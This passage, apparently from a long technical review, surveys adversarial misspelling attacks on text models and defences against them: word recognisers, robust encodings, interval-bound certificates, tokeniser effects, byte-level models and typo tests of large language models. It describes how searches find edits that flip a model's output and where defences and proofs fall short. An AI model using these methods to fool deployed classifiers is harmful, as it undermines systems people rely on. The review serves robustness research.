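The mixture recovered half of the loss and lowered the score on clean text only from 34.20 to 33.53. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions help because they move the other letters closer together or further apart, so the model learns to tolerate displaced letters. Deletions also resemble the missing letters that were common in the German sample.

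The benefit depends on how many words are misspelled. The mixture raised the score from 27.93 to 31.32 when about 10% of the words had errors, but by only 0.22 when about 2% did. It made no clear difference on Reddit posts, where spelling mistakes are less of a problem than slang, new words and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique". None of these tests involved an attacker, so they show only that such training helps with careless spelling.

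### Recognising the words before classifying them

Pruthi and colleagues got better results by training a separate network to predict the words the writer meant, then giving its output to the classifier in place of the original text. This word recogniser is a semi-character recurrent network, a type that Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced in 2017. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter, and a count of each character in between. With 66 possible characters, that takes 3 × 66 = 198 numbers.

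"Problem" and "probelm" have the same first letter, last letter and inner letters, so the network receives the same 198 numbers for both. Swapping inner letters therefore has no effect. Deleting an inner letter lowers one count by 1, and substituting one lowers one count and raises another. An LSTM then reads the sentence in both directions and predicts the correct word at each position. It needs the context to distinguish real words that have the same 198 numbers, such as "casual" and "causal". Pruthi and colleagues trained the network to restore words in film reviews that they had misspelled at random.

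The recogniser knows 10,000 words and labels anything else as unknown. About 5% of the words in the test reviews never appeared in the training reviews, so this happens often. Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways to handle it:

- Pass-through leaves the word as the writer typed it.
- The neutral fallback replaces it with "a", a word about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
- The background fallback asks a second recogniser, trained on a larger collection of film reviews, with a vocabulary of 78,470 words.

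The background fallback made the fewest mistakes, leaving 6.9% of words wrong when every eligible word had an error, compared with 10.2% for pass-through, 10.6% for the neutral word and 11.2% for the spelling checker. But it didn't give the best protection, because an attacker needs only one harmful output and benefits from having many different outputs to try.

Pruthi and colleagues call this property sensitivity. They take one word, try all its allowed misspellings, and divide the number of distinct inputs that reach the classifier by the number of misspellings. Suppose a word has 200 misspellings, and the main recogniser restores 150 and labels 50 as unknown. Suppose also that the background recogniser restores 40 of those 50 and turns the other ten into ten different wrong words. For a classifier that reads letters, the result is:

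| Fallback | Misspellings restored | Distinct inputs | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 150 | 51 | 25.5% |
| Neutral word | 150 | 2 | 1% |
| Background recogniser | 190 | 11 | 5.5% |

The background recogniser makes a fifth as many mistakes as the neutral fallback, but with it an attacker can choose from ten wrong words, rather than only the word "a" with the fallback.

The measured results follow this pattern. The accuracy figures are for film reviews after one edit:

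| Fallback | Sensitivity, BERT | Accuracy, BERT | Sensitivity, word-level LSTM | Accuracy, word-level LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recogniser | | 45.8% | | 58.6% |
| Pass-through | 30.3% | 68.0% | 11.3% | 63.2% |
| Background recogniser | 14.7% | 73.0% | 13.1% | 59.6% |
| Neutral word | 11.3% | 75.0% | 11.3% | 63.2% |

For the word-level LSTM, pass-through works as well as the neutral word, because the LSTM turns all unrecognised strings into its unknown-word token. The recogniser also helps this LSTM much less than it helps BERT. Attacks on a word-level model work mainly by erasing an important word, and replacing that word with "a" erases it too, so only restoring the word helps. With swaps, which the recogniser can't distinguish from the original spelling, the LSTM's accuracy stayed at 80.1%, the same as on unaltered text.

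Sensitivity is the number of distinct outputs divided by the number of possible edits, so it can only be compared between recognisers facing the same edits. The neutral fallback's sensitivity is 17.5% for swaps and 0.8% for insertions, although insertions do more damage. A word has only about six possible swaps, so even a single output for all of them gives a sensitivity of roughly 17%. The same word may have more than a hundred possible insertions, which makes the percentage for a single output much lower.

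The best fallback depends on the task. Falling back to a neutral word lowered BERT's accuracy by 2 points on unaltered film reviews, but by 5 points when the task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, because it replaced correctly spelled names. On that second task, pass-through did not lower accuracy on unaltered text, and it kept accuracy at 84.5% after one edit.

### Giving confusable words the same code

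A recogniser can fail badly when the attacker may misspell more words. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) allowed one edit in every word, with the first and last letters fixed. Even "the movie was miserable" then has 431,842,320 versions. Across six language tasks, BERT with a neutral-fallback recogniser averaged 35.3% accuracy under attack. The attack tried only a tiny fraction of the versions, so accuracy against the worst misspellings is probably lower.

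One defence sorts the 100,000 most frequent words into groups and replaces every word with the most frequent member of its group, without trying to guess the intended word. "At" and "aunt" can both become "aut" with one edit. If they belong to different groups, "aut" can be assigned to only one of those groups, so an attacker can use it to disguise the word in the other. If they share a group, the classifier receives the same input for "at", "aunt" and "aut", and the edit has no effect.

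The safest grouping puts any two words that share a misspelling together. But this creates long chains, in which "at" ends up with "about" because each shares a misspelling with some word in between. A second version therefore balances stability, which means that a word's misspellings lead to as few different groups as possible, against fidelity, which means that the classifier can still tell important words apart. In the formula that Jones and colleagues use, merging two words with frequencies p and q causes a fidelity loss of 2pq/(p + q). The loss is 1% if each word makes up 1% of a text, but only 0.002% if one of them makes up 0.001% instead. The method starts with every word in its own group and keeps making the merger that most improves the weighted total of stability and fidelity, until no merger improves it.

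After this step, few of the possible misspellings make any difference. For 66% of film-review sentences, all the allowed versions produce the same sequence of codes, and most of the rest produce fewer than nine. A tester can run the classifier on each sequence and know the exact accuracy under attack, despite the astronomical number of misspelled texts. These are the averages over the six tasks, all with BERT as the classifier:

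| Defence | Unaltered text | Search-based attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 6.6% | |
| Training on random misspellings | 83.1% | 12.2% | |
| Word recognition, neutral word | 78.2% | 35.3% | |
| Safest grouping | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Balanced grouping | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The guarantee lowers accuracy on unaltered text by 10 points, and by more on tasks that depend on exact wording. For example, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 84.6% to 69.1%. The guarantee also covers only the edits that Jones and colleagues allowed, so two changes in one word or a changed first letter can still cause errors.

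Most readers would not put up with an error in every word, so this test is harsher than a realistic attack. Even in this test, the balanced grouping guarantees 80.7% accuracy on film reviews, while the best recogniser reached 75.0% against just a single edit. On unaltered reviews the recogniser is more accurate, with 88.3% against the grouping's 83.1%. The grouping works with any classifier, so a developer could also place it in front of an LSTM, though Jones and colleagues report results only for BERT.

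### Proving that no allowed edit works

Certification is an attempt to prove that no allowed change can alter the model's answer, without testing each change. The usual method, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the network with a range and calculates how the range changes at every step.

Take the single-number network from the background section, with W = 0.5, U = 1 and b = 0, and let a negative final state mean a negative review. Suppose the first word and all its allowed replacements have embeddings between −0.9 and −0.5, and the second word always has the value 0.1. The hyperbolic tangent never decreases, so it is enough to follow the two ends of the range:

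- after the first word: from tanh(−0.9) to tanh(−0.5), or −0.72 to −0.46
- after the second word: from tanh(0.5 × −0.72 + 0.1) to tanh(0.5 × −0.46 + 0.1), or −0.25 to −0.13

The whole range is negative, so no replacement can make the model classify the review as positive. If the range had included zero, the proof would have failed, but there might still have been no successful attack.

Such false alarms are common because interval arithmetic doesn't track how values depend on each other. Suppose a gate in an LSTM has the value x and the content it controls has the value 1 − x, where x is 0 for one word and 1 for another. Their product is 0 for both words. Interval arithmetic uses only the range of each factor, which is 0 to 1, so it allows any product from 0 to 1.

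Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain why misspellings cause further problems for interval bounds. The bounds need an input of fixed length, so they can't directly handle inserted or deleted letters. If the attacker may substitute any letter at any position, the range at each position has to cover the whole alphabet. The ranges then include every possible text of that length, so the proof can't succeed.

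### Certificates for LSTMs

*Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) presents ARC, a method that also handles deletions and insertions of words. Because an LSTM reads text in order, altered texts that begin the same way share the same state until they differ, so ARC computes that state only once. It also groups the states by how much of the original text the LSTM has covered and which edits the attacker has used.

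For example, suppose an attacker deletes one word from "to the movie". If it is one of the first two words, the LSTM has processed either "to" or "the" when it reaches "movie". ARC merges the two possible states into one range and continues from there. The number of LSTM steps therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the number of altered texts grows far faster. The merged range is wider than necessary. Joining a range of 1 to 2 with one of 10 to 12, for instance, gives 1 to 12, which includes values in neither range.

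On film-review sentences, Zhang and colleagues allowed up to two deletions of common words such as "the" and up to two synonyms. They also checked every altered version to find the true accuracy under attack:

| Training of the LSTM | Unaltered text | Proved by ARC | True accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 4.6% | 68.9% |
| With HotFlip examples | 84.0% | 4.3% | 74.6% |
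| With ARC's bounds | 82.5% | 72.5% | 77.0% |

The ordinary LSTM resists the attack on most sentences, but ARC can prove this for very few. For ARC to prove more, developers have to train the network to keep its ranges narrow. The proved share also falls as more changes are allowed. For an LSTM trained against duplicated words and synonyms, it fell from 63.7% with one change of each kind to 41.7% with five, when a sentence could have about 10 billion versions.

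Zhang and colleagues didn't test ARC on misspellings. It might still help protect a word-level LSTM, because a single rule could cover nearly all misspellings by replacing a word with the unknown-word token, up to a set number of times. For a character-level model, ARC's ranges would have to cover many different misspellings and would be much wider.

Long texts are another obstacle, because interval bounds can widen at every step. For example, a network's state might be two numbers, which each step replaces with 0.6 times their sum and 0.6 times their difference. The length of any deviation in the state then shrinks by 15% per step, to 19% of its original value after ten steps. But interval arithmetic adds the two uncertainties whether the numbers are added or subtracted, so each range grows by 20% per step and is 6.2 times as wide after ten. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation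 over Unbounded Contexts*, use a similar network to show how bounds can explode while the network itself is stable. In the LSTMs and gated recurrent units they trained, the ranges became too wide to be useful after a few dozen tokens.

Training can push this limit further. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) used interval bounds to train an LSTM to detect whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, even if an attacker replaced every word between them. The proof succeeded for all 1,000 test sequences, but these had only 3 to 10 words. On the longer IMDB reviews, Zhang and colleagues proved 71.0% accuracy for a bidirectional LSTM against an attacker allowed just two synonyms.

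### Certificates for letter edits

The certificates for convolutional classifiers by Abad Rocamora and colleagues do cover inserted, deleted and substituted letters. They use a limit, G, on how much one edit can change the gap between the right label's score and any other label's. If the smallest gap is 2.6 and G is 1, two edits can't change the label. The bound γ for dynamics models works the same way, but with the size of the signal's perturbation instead of the number of edits. The researchers find G by multiplying together the most that each layer can magnify a change. During training, they rescale every layer so that G never exceeds 1.

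This rescaling makes the classifier much less accurate. The model with 38.80% proved accuracy against one edit labelled only 74.80% of unaltered news items correctly. Checking every one-edit version put its true accuracy under attack at 62.07%, so the proof also missed many items that were safe. For film-review sentences, the highest proved accuracy was 18.69% against one edit and 1.83% against two. Longer texts were easier to certify, probably because one letter matters less in them. The proof is much faster than checking every version, taking about a hundredth of a second per news item instead of 29 seconds.

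A certificate can also be statistical. Randomised smoothing classifies thousands of randomly altered copies of a text and picks the most common label, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Zhang and colleagues compared a smoothing method with ARC on IMDB reviews, allowing two synonym substitutions. The smoothing method certified 86.7% of reviews and ARC certified 79.6%.

*CERT-ED* (2024) defines its guarantee by the number of tokens an attacker may insert, delete or substitute. If tokens are words, a misspelled word counts as one substitution however many of its letters have changed, but if tokens are letters, each letter edit counts separately.

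### Defences in use

According to Sperduti and Moreo, industrial systems commonly handle misspellings by correcting or standardising text before processing it. They warn that this can't solve the whole problem, because there isn't always one correct form. "Labor" and "labour" are both right, and standardising dialect can remove information that a task needs. They also report that researchers have proposed few new defences since large language models arrived, probably because experiments on such models are expensive.

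## Judging whether the results hold for other architectures and larger models

Most attacks on recurrent text models date from 2016 to 2020, and most language software now uses other designs. An old result still applies if its cause is still present. For example, the weakness caused by the unknown-word token largely disappears in a model that reads letters or word fragments, even a recurrent one. But turning a gradient into a real word is difficult in every architecture, because text is discrete. A tester can separate these cases by varying the architecture, input units and training data one at a time, but few published comparisons do this.

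### Recurrent and attention-based models

Transformers, such as BERT, are the main alternative to recurrent networks. A transformer reads all the words at once, and in each layer, self-attention updates every word's vector with a weighted average over the whole text.

Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, compared three classifiers of Yelp reviews. One was an LSTM that reads in both directions and has an attention layer on top. Another was BERT, which had learned from a large body of general text before training on the reviews. The third was a smaller BERT with three layers and no such pre-training. Hsieh and colleagues took 100 reviews that all three classified correctly and tried to change the label by replacing a single word:

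| How the attack chose the change | LSTM | BERT | Small BERT, no pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Synonyms from a list | 27% | 6% | 15% |
| Word with the most attention, any replacement | 62% | 17% | 35% |
| Most influential word, any replacement | 79% | 52% | 53% |
| Most influential word, replacement that least changes the sentence vector | 78% | 50% | 53% |

The small BERT best shows the effect of architecture because it lacks BERT's pre-training. It was less accurate than the LSTM on ordinary reviews (87.3% against 90.7%), yet all the attacks in the table except the random one succeeded much less often against it. Replacing the word with the least attention, however, fooled the small BERT 32% of the time and the LSTM only 16%. Pre-training helped against synonym attacks but made almost no difference against searches that start from the most influential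 word.

The human ratings weaken this result considerably. For the attack in the last row, raters gave the original label to 68.8% of the altered reviews targeting BERT, but to only 52.1% of those targeting the LSTM. With two labels, guessing would give 50%. If the rated reviews are typical of the successful attacks, the share of real adversarial examples is about 0.78 × 0.521 = 40.6% for the LSTM and 0.50 × 0.688 = 34.4% for BERT. The gap shrinks from 28 points to 6, which could easily be chance with 100 reviews. The ratings were probably poor because the attack used the target model's own sentence vectors to measure similarity, and the LSTM's were a worse guide to meaning.

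The comparison is also uneven for the attention attack. The LSTM has one attention layer, whose weights directly set how much each word contributes to the result. For BERT, the attack averaged the weights of the 12 attention heads in the first layer, which is much further from the output.

Hsieh and colleagues also tested English-to-German translation with one common typo in a random word of each sentence. The LSTM's BLEU score fell from 25.10 to 13.44, a loss of 46%, while a transformer's fell from 34.90 to 26.02, a loss of 25%. But they trained the LSTM on 453,000 sentence pairs and downloaded a pretrained transformer, so the difference could come from the training as much as from the architecture.

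### The argument that attention contains the damage

Hsieh and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. In self-attention, the score that determines how much word i draws on word j is

s(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two words' vectors and W_Q and W_K are weight matrices. If an attacker shifts one word's vector by Δx, every other word keeps all its scores except the one for the altered word, which changes by xᵢᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ Δx. This is the dot product of xᵢ with a fixed vector. In a space with many dimensions, most vectors are nearly at right angles to any fixed one, so most of these changes are small. If the word vectors are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and Δx has length at most δ, the average change is at most

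C · δ / √d, where C = ‖W_Q‖ · ‖W_K‖

With 400 dimensions, C = 1 and δ = 1, that is 0.05. In a recurrent network, by contrast, changing one word alters every later state.

This argument gives a limit on the size of the change for attention, but for the recurrent network it shows only that something changes. In the single-number network from the background section, every state was slightly different, but an input's effect on the state had almost vanished after ten steps. The bound also covers only the scores of one layer. The altered word's own content still enters the averages, and Hsieh and colleagues observed the change spreading to the whole sentence in later layers. The argument also assumes that word vectors are spread evenly over a sphere, which real ones aren't.

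Their measurements are more informative than the theorem. Replacing one word changed the LSTM's internal vectors by 83% of their original length on average, and BERT's by 56%. That fits the claim that attention limits the damage, although pre-training may explain some of the difference.

This advantage against word replacements doesn't extend to every misspelling. In the experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, one chosen letter edit left BERT less accurate than a word-level LSTM. Predicting a model's weakness therefore requires considering its input units as well as its architecture.

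### How a tokeniser splits a misspelled word

A tokeniser is the program that divides text into the units a model reads. Many language models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and joins neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of rules. It learns the list before the model's training by repeatedly joining the pair that occurs most often. Here is a short, made-up list applied to "problem" and to the same word with two letters swapped:

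| Rules applied in order | problem | probelm |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | p r o b l e m | p r o b e l m |
| join p+r, o+b, pr+ob | prob l e m | prob e l m |
| join e+l | prob l e m | prob el m |
| join l+e, le+m | prob lem | prob el m |
| join prob+lem | problem | prob el m |

The tokenizer turns "problem" into one token but splits the misspelling "probelm" into three, "prob", "el" and "m", because swapping the letters removes the pairs that the last merge rules would join. The model was trained on the single token many times, but perhaps never on that three-token sequence.

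An edit to one part of a word can also change the token boundaries in another part. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3's tokeniser keeps "applicant" whole but splits "applicable" into "app" and "licable". The two words share their first seven letters, but their first tokens differ.

A misspelling therefore does two things at once. It changes the letters, and it breaks the word into unusual pieces. An experiment can separate them by keeping the spelling correct and changing only the split. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, did this with school mathematics problems from a test called GSM8K, giving the models every character as its own token:

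| Model | Normal tokens | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 82.8% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 85.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 58.9% | 24.0% |

The largest models lost little performance when words were split into unusual pieces, so the splitting alone can't be the main reason misspellings harm them. In small models, the splitting alone does serious damage. The tokeniser may therefore explain the harm in a small model but not in a large one from the same family.

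### Recurrent models that read bytes

A model can avoid tokenisers by reading bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 in which a computer stores text. In English, one byte is usually one character. Byte sequences are several times longer than token sequences, so self-attention needs much more computation, because every position interacts with every other. This has revived interest in models that carry a fixed-size state from step to step.

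State-space models are the most prominent of these. Mamba, for example, updates its state by

h(k) = A(k) · h(k−1) + B(k) · x(k)

This resembles the recurrent equation from the background section, but without the hyperbolic tangent. The matrices A and B depend on the current input and control how much the model keeps and how much it adds, much as the gates of an LSTM do.

Wang, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024), in *MambaByte*, trained a byte-level Mamba with 972 million parameters and compared it with a subword Mamba of about the same size and training cost. They divided books into blocks of 100 words, put random errors into every other block, and measured how well the models predicted the clean blocks in between. Their measure was perplexity. A perplexity of 33 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 33 equally likely words, and both models scored about that on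 ordinary text. The table shows how much the errors added:

| Random errors | Subword Mamba | Byte-level Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of bytes dropped | +16.9 | +8.5 |
| 30% of bytes dropped | +213.2 | +31.7 |
| Swaps at a rate of 5% | +29.0 | +9.3 |
| Swaps at a rate of 30% | +630.6 | +28.7 |
| 5% of bytes repeated | +6.3 | +6.2 |
| 30% of bytes repeated | +28.4 | +26.6 |

When 5% of bytes were dropped, which damages roughly a quarter of the words, the subword model lost twice as much as the byte model. Because both models use the same recurrent design, this is good evidence that the input units matter. But repeated letters harmed both models about equally, so reading bytes doesn't help against every kind of error.

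Hwang and colleagues provide the opposite comparison, in which the units stay the same and the architecture changes. They trained several models on the same clean web text and tested them on HellaSwag, where a model picks the right continuation of a passage from four options. Then they altered the passages by dropping or repeating characters, changing capitals, or spacing out the letters. To compare models of different ability, they calculate what share of the accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing survives the changes:

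| Model | Clean text | Altered text, average | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes, attention | 40.5% | 30.7% | 36.9% |
| Bytes, Mamba | 42.0% | 30.9% | 34.5% |
| Subword tokens, attention | 54.5% | 30.9% | 20.2% |

The recurrent and attention-based byte models score almost the same. This comparison isolates recurrence better than the one by Hsieh and colleagues, and it gives no sign that recurrence makes a model more fragile. But all the scores on altered text are close to chance, so real differences would be hard to detect.

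The last row also shows how much the conclusion depends on the measure. The subword model does no worse than the byte models on altered text, but it gets a lower robustness score because it did much better on clean text, so its performance dropped further.

Hwang and colleagues' design, H-Net, does better on both clean and altered text. A small encoder made mostly of Mamba layers reads the bytes and compares each position's vector with the one before. It starts a new chunk where the two vectors point in sufficiently different directions, and a larger transformer then processes the chunks. H-Net thus learns where to divide the text, and it often finds the boundary between two words even when the space is missing. At the larger of two sizes, a version with two levels of chunks scored 62.2% on clean text and 40.9% on altered text, compared with 58.0% and 32.3% for a subword transformer.

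About four fifths of H-Net's advantage over the transformer on altered text comes from the two tests that change capitals. On the test that drops characters, which is the closest of the five to ordinary misspelling, H-Net scored 34.7% and the transformer 30.7%. The result is so far stronger evidence about unusual capitals than about typos.

Both studies used random changes. A byte-level model receives every misspelling as a different input, and in the experiment by Pruthi and colleagues this gave an attacker more options against a letter-based LSTM. A byte-level model could therefore handle accidental typos better but still be more vulnerable to deliberate misspellings.

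### Typing errors in large language models

Large language models are trained on enormous amounts of text, including many misspellings, so a few typos might be expected not to affect them. Zhao and colleagues tested this with their keyboard-based typo generator on 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, in 12 languages. They added typos equal in number to 10%, 40% or 70% of the words. They left numbers and number words unchanged, so that a wrong answer to a mathematics problem couldn't be due to an altered figure.

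With typos at a rate of 10%, the instruction-tuned models (those with extra training to follow requests) lost between about 4% and 10% of their average score. The loss fell with size for Gemma models, from 9.9% at 1 billion parameters to 5.7% at 4 billion and 3.7% at 12 billion. It did not fall consistently for Qwen models, which lost 5.7% at 1.7 billion, 8.2% at 4 billion and 5.7% at 8 billion. Giving the models more worked examples in the prompt raised their scores but did not reduce the loss from typos.

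The effect of errors varied greatly by task. Performance at judging whether one sentence follows from another hardly changed at the lowest error rate. On mathematics problems, Qwen's accuracy fell from about 40% to 27% at the highest rate. One misread word can make a whole series of calculations wrong, whereas a sentence often contains several clues to its meaning.

The type of error mattered too. These are the scores of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma on mathematics problems with three kinds of error:

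| Error rate | Simulated typing errors | Errors from Wikipedia edits | Random letter edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 46.9% |
| 40% | 42.7% | 36.2% | 26.0% |
| 70% | 38.8% | 16.4% | 12.0% |

At high error rates, the Wikipedia errors hurt performance much more than the simulated ones. Some of them replace a word with one that has a different meaning, so not every wrong answer reflects a weakness in the model. Even so, good results on simulated typos don't guarantee good results on real ones.

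English was among the most robust languages. At the 10% rate, Gemma's average English score rose from 56.4 to 57.5, probably by chance. Its score fell by 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian, and Qwen's fell by 17.5% in Bengali. Zhao and colleagues attribute the differences between languages to the amount of training text and the script. Russian fits only the second explanation, since there is plenty of Russian text to train on.

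Other writing systems need their own tests because people make different typing errors in them. A Korean typist enters single letters, which the computer combines into syllable blocks, so a slip usually changes part of a block. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) simulated such slips and found that the accuracy of all four models tested fell steadily as the slips became more frequent. It concludes that larger models don't solve the problem. Many people type Chinese by entering the sound of a word and choosing the characters from a list, so the READIN benchmark includes errors from that process, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026).

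The models in the study by Zhao and colleagues have at most 13 billion parameters, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. The exact losses in the study probably overstate how much ordinary typos hurt these newer models. Peters and Martins had already found that swapped letters hurt GPT-3.5 much less than they hurt a small translation model.

### Reading through noise after every letter

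Zhuo and colleagues went far beyond ordinary typos. They wanted to stop people from copying exam questions into a chatbot, so they inserted one to three invisible characters after every visible one. A person sees the original question. The model receives single letters separated by meaningless tokens. These are the scores on the GSM8K mathematics problems:

| Model | No noise | One per character | Two | Three |
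|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters, reasoning mode | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion, reasoning mode | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved most problems when three quarters of the characters were noise. Llama failed on nearly all of them when a single invisible character followed each visible one. Llama is larger than the smaller Qwen model and both are transformers, so neither size nor attention explains the gap between them. Training is the more likely cause, though some of the gap may come from the prompts, which were in Chinese for Qwen and in English for Llama.

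The models differ partly in how often they clean up the noisy text. Without its reasoning mode, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote out a cleaned version of the problem in 67% of its answers, compared with 5% for Llama. Showing the models a single example of this cleaning raised Qwen's accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8% and Llama's from 10.0% to 50.8%. A low score under noise may therefore mean that a model can handle the noise but doesn't do so unprompted.

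The tolerance also does not hold in every setting. Without reasoning mode, Qwen's accuracy fell from 43.4% to 5.2% when a long, irrelevant and equally noisy introduction was added, though the same introduction without noise made almost no difference. Adding a visible letter "A" after each character lowered its accuracy to 3.2%, because the tokeniser joined many of the added letters to their neighbours. This unusually large drop disappeared when Zhuo and colleagues forced the tokeniser to treat every character separately.

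The noise keeps every original letter in order, so the model has to ignore extra characters but never has to fill in missing ones. A misspelling that deletes or replaces letters removes information, and success on this test doesn't show that a model can recover it.

### Where the network repairs a misspelling

A subword transformer has to reassemble split words whether or not they contain mistakes. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that this happens mainly in the early and middle layers. The last piece of a split word draws heavily on the pieces before it in the first two layers, and less in later ones. By the middle layers, a simple classifier using the network's internal vectors could tell real words from invented ones with 89% accuracy. For 23% of split words, however, the vector at the last piece never yielded the whole word. According to *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), attention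 first gathers the pieces, and the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then retrieve a vector for the whole word.

This ability develops during training. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, gave successive versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model the same programming prompts with the words split in unusual ways. They measured how far the vector at the end of the prompt moved from its normal position. Although the model had seen only the standard splits, the shift became much smaller as training progressed, without ever vanishing. Prompts with typos showed a similar pattern. In both cases, however, the shift grew in the final layer.

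Parts of the network that deal specifically with typos are harder to find. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identified "typo neurons", which respond more strongly to misspelled text, and switched them off. In one comparison, accuracy on misspelled words was 46% with the typo neurons off and 61% with random neurons off. Accuracy on correctly spelled words also fell, from 91% to 73%, so the typo neurons seem to help process words in general, not only correct typos. The method also can't distinguish attention heads that repair typos from those that typos disrupt, a limitation noted in the paper.

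These findings suggest why a larger model can handle many misspellings, but they don't let a tester predict which ones will cause errors.

### Random errors and chosen ones

Nearly all the tests of large language models above use errors that were not selected to cause a particular mistake. In the earlier example, seven of a text's 6,860 one-edit versions fooled the model. If only one version fools a larger model, the risk from a random typo falls by 86%, but an attacker who tries every version still succeeds.

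In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared gradient-guided token replacements with random ones on four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. They picked positions in a text at random and used the gradient, as HotFlip does, to list 50 promising replacements for the token at each position. They tried all 50 and kept the one that made the text hardest for the model to predict. In all six models, these tokens did more damage than random tokens in the same positions. The experiment shows that gradients still find harmful changes in transformers, but not that small misspellings would be enough, because it replaced whole tokens and didn't require the text to keep its meaning.

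There is some evidence for misspellings too. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Gan and colleagues (2024) found that a few adversarial typos substantially reduced models' performance on reasoning tasks. The newer search methods described earlier also succeeded against BERT almost every time.

Attacking a current chatbot is harder in practice because many of the searches rank edits by the probabilities a classifier assigns to its labels, and a service that returns only text doesn't provide these. An attacker could still try edits one by one and read the answers, or develop them on an open model and hope they transfer. Testing a model only with random typos would miss both kinds of attack.
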